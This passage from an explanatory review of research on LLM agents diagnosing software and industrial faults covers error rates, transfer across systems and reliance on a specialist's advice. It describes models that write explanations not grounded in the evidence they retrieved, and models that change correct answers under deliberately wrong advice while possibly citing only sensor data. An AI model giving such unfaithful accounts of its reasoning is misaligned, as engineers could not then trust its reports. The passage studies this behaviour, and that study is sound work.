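| Failure | With Sonnet | With Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what a measurement meant, for example by confusing the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Reported a link without checking the requests that passed along it | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Trusted the most conspicuous anomaly too much | 42.0% | 32.7% |
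| Took missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |

Two of these failures also affect conventional methods. SimpleRCA relies on conspicuous anomalies by design, and Nezha can treat a lack of signals from a service as a sign that it is healthy. Language models can make the same errors and still produce a fluent explanation. The percentages cover only failed investigations, and Sonnet had about half as many of those as Qwen, so they do not show that Sonnet misread measurements more often overall.

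### Does the text show what produced the answer?

Even a correct path can be unfaithful. An agent might blame the payment service because of one striking error message, then write a path that leads there. This could have happened in Lu and colleagues' study, because they prompted the agent at the end of each investigation to summarise its evidence and report a root cause and a path, but did not require it to support every link with a query.

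The agent's queries are firmer evidence than its summary because they record what it retrieved. If it never retrieved any requests between payment and checkout, it cannot have observed the fault spreading along that link, although it may have guessed correctly from general knowledge. The table above shows that unchecked links were common among wrong diagnoses. Lu and colleagues did not code correct diagnoses for unchecked links.

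An agent can also retrieve evidence and then ignore it, so the researchers checked whether each step followed up on relevant services from the previous result. ThinkDepth.ai did so at least partly in 54.3% of steps with Sonnet and 24.9% with Qwen. This suggests that evidence guided the investigations more closely with Sonnet, but it does not show that the evidence determined the final answer.

Scoring the evidence that a text mentions has the same limitation, because a model can mention a log message that had no influence on its diagnosis. The 2025 CCF AIOps Challenge, described in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), uses this kind of scoring when it gives agents credit for covering the key evidence in each type of data.

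Riddell and colleagues tested the dependence more directly by withholding one type of alert at a time and measuring the effect on the diagnoses. Without metrics, the models' accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, their accuracy in naming the fault type fell by up to 13 points. Traces record the calls between services, yet removing them usually increased the share of valid paths, in one case by 28 points. The researchers found that the models focused on those calls and missed other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

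These experiments show which types of data affected the answers, but not whether any particular explanation was faithful. To test an explanation, a tester could remove the failed requests on one link the agent had cited, then run the agent again. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester would need several runs with and without those requests. If the answer stayed the same, the agent might not have relied on that link, or the remaining evidence might have been enough. Removing the other evidence as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

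### Another system, another fault

A method that works on one software system may do badly on another. In the RCAEval benchmark, BARO ranked the root cause first in 67% of one set of Train Ticket failures but 14% of the corresponding set from Online Boutique. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited rankings that combine results from several systems, covering 11 subsystems across OpenRCA, RCAEval and a third family of benchmarks. Engineers often take the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system, although a different method may work better there.

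Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer between systems. They turned their list of failures, which they had derived from Train Ticket, into DiagGuard, an add-on for agents. One part keeps the investigation tied to evidence, and the other verifies the diagnosis. They tested DiagGuard on 400 incidents from an online shop and 57 from another demonstration system. The same kinds of failure occurred in these systems, and DiagGuard reduced them. It also raised the share of correct root causes in every combination of agent and model tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

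This tests new systems, but not unseen faults. None of these studies withheld a type of fault from a language model, which would be hard to do because, unlike the known training set of a bearing network, a language model's training data may include descriptions of almost any software fault. The data may also include the public code and documentation of Train Ticket or Online Boutique. Good results on those systems are therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on a company's private software.

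The studies also provide little evidence about diagnosis under changed operating conditions. The workload in the new Train Ticket recordings varied continually, which makes them more realistic than earlier ones. But the published scores combine all workloads, so they do not show whether a diagnosis that is right under light traffic would stay right under heavy traffic.

### A language model with a specialist's advice

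In industrial plants, a language model may have to combine sensor data with the output of an existing diagnostic tool. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, by Donghwan Kim, tests whether combining them improves the diagnosis. It also measures how easily one sentence of advice can override the evidence, which matters for the faithfulness of any explanation. The models only had to choose a label from a fixed list, so the paper does not examine propagation paths or written explanations.

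Kim asked each of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, about every case three times. The first prompt contained only the evidence. The second repeated the first, to measure how often an answer changes without new information. The third added an outside diagnosis.

The main test used 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, 25 from each of six classes. The outside diagnosis came from a simple statistical classifier trained on other runs of the same plant.

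| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the specialist's prediction | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Whichever of the two separate answers was correct | 92.76% |

The specialist's prediction improved the language models' answers, but a plant would have done better by an average of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0) using the specialist alone. The last row is a theoretical limit, because reaching it requires knowing in advance which answer is correct. The limit might be lower with another specialist, because Kim chose one that made enough errors and disagreed with the models often enough to study how they combined the two sources.

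The models' failures came mostly from not adopting the specialist's correct predictions. Across all seven models, there were 295 cases in which the specialist was right and the model's first answer was wrong. In 140 of these, the model still gave a wrong answer after seeing the specialist's prediction. In another 99 cases, the model's first answer was right and the specialist was wrong. The model changed to a wrong answer after seeing the prediction in 15 of those.

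These averages combine opposite patterns, neither of which amounts to weighing the evidence case by case. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 96.6% of the specialist's corrections but kept only 25% of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted none of the corrections.

Different instructions changed how often the models made each of the two errors but didn't solve the problem. When Kim told the models to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better, accuracy was 76.1%. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier answer, accuracy fell to 72.2%. With this second prompt, the models never gave up a correct answer, but they rejected 72.9% of the corrections.

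### Wrong advice and physical evidence

Wrong advice overturned some correct answers in all five of Kim's datasets, which also included three sets of bearing recordings and data from a machine that etches semiconductor wafers. On the etching data, the models gave 23 correct answers without advice. Deliberately wrong advice overturned six of them, while repeating the original prompt overturned none. The sensor data was the same each time, so the advice must have caused the changes. If a model then justified its new answer by citing only the sensor data, its explanation would be unfaithful.

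Kim tested whether better evidence would make the models more resistant. For the CWRU bearings, one prompt gave general facts about the vibration spectrum, including rough shares of energy near the fault frequencies. The other listed those frequencies with the fault that produces each one, and gave the strength of the corresponding peaks in the envelope spectrum. For one recording, it listed the outer-ring fault frequency (BPFO) as 107.3 Hz and included a peak at 108.4 Hz that was 23.5 times as strong as its surroundings.

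The comparison covered only cases that a model diagnosed correctly from both versions. With the physical evidence, wrong advice overturned fewer answers in six of the seven models. The average reduction was 24.6 percentage points, after subtracting changes that occurred when the prompt was repeated.

This fits the idea that a model holds on to a diagnosis better when it can connect the evidence to a fault mechanism. But the second prompt also contained more information than the first. Ordinary signal processing had already found the peak, and the prompt explained what such a peak meant, so the result does not show that a language model could discover the mechanism in a raw recording. On Tennessee Eastman, Kim regrouped the same measurements by part of the plant without adding any physical calculation, and the models did not become more resistant.

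Kim did not test unseen faults, because the correct answer was always on the list of possible answers. On Tennessee Eastman, the specialist had also trained on all six classes. Kim also did not test a specialist trained at one speed or load and used at another. For two of the bearing datasets, the specialists were tested on bearings that were not in their training data. On CWRU, Kim held out only individual recordings, so a specialist could have trained on the same damaged bearing at a different load.
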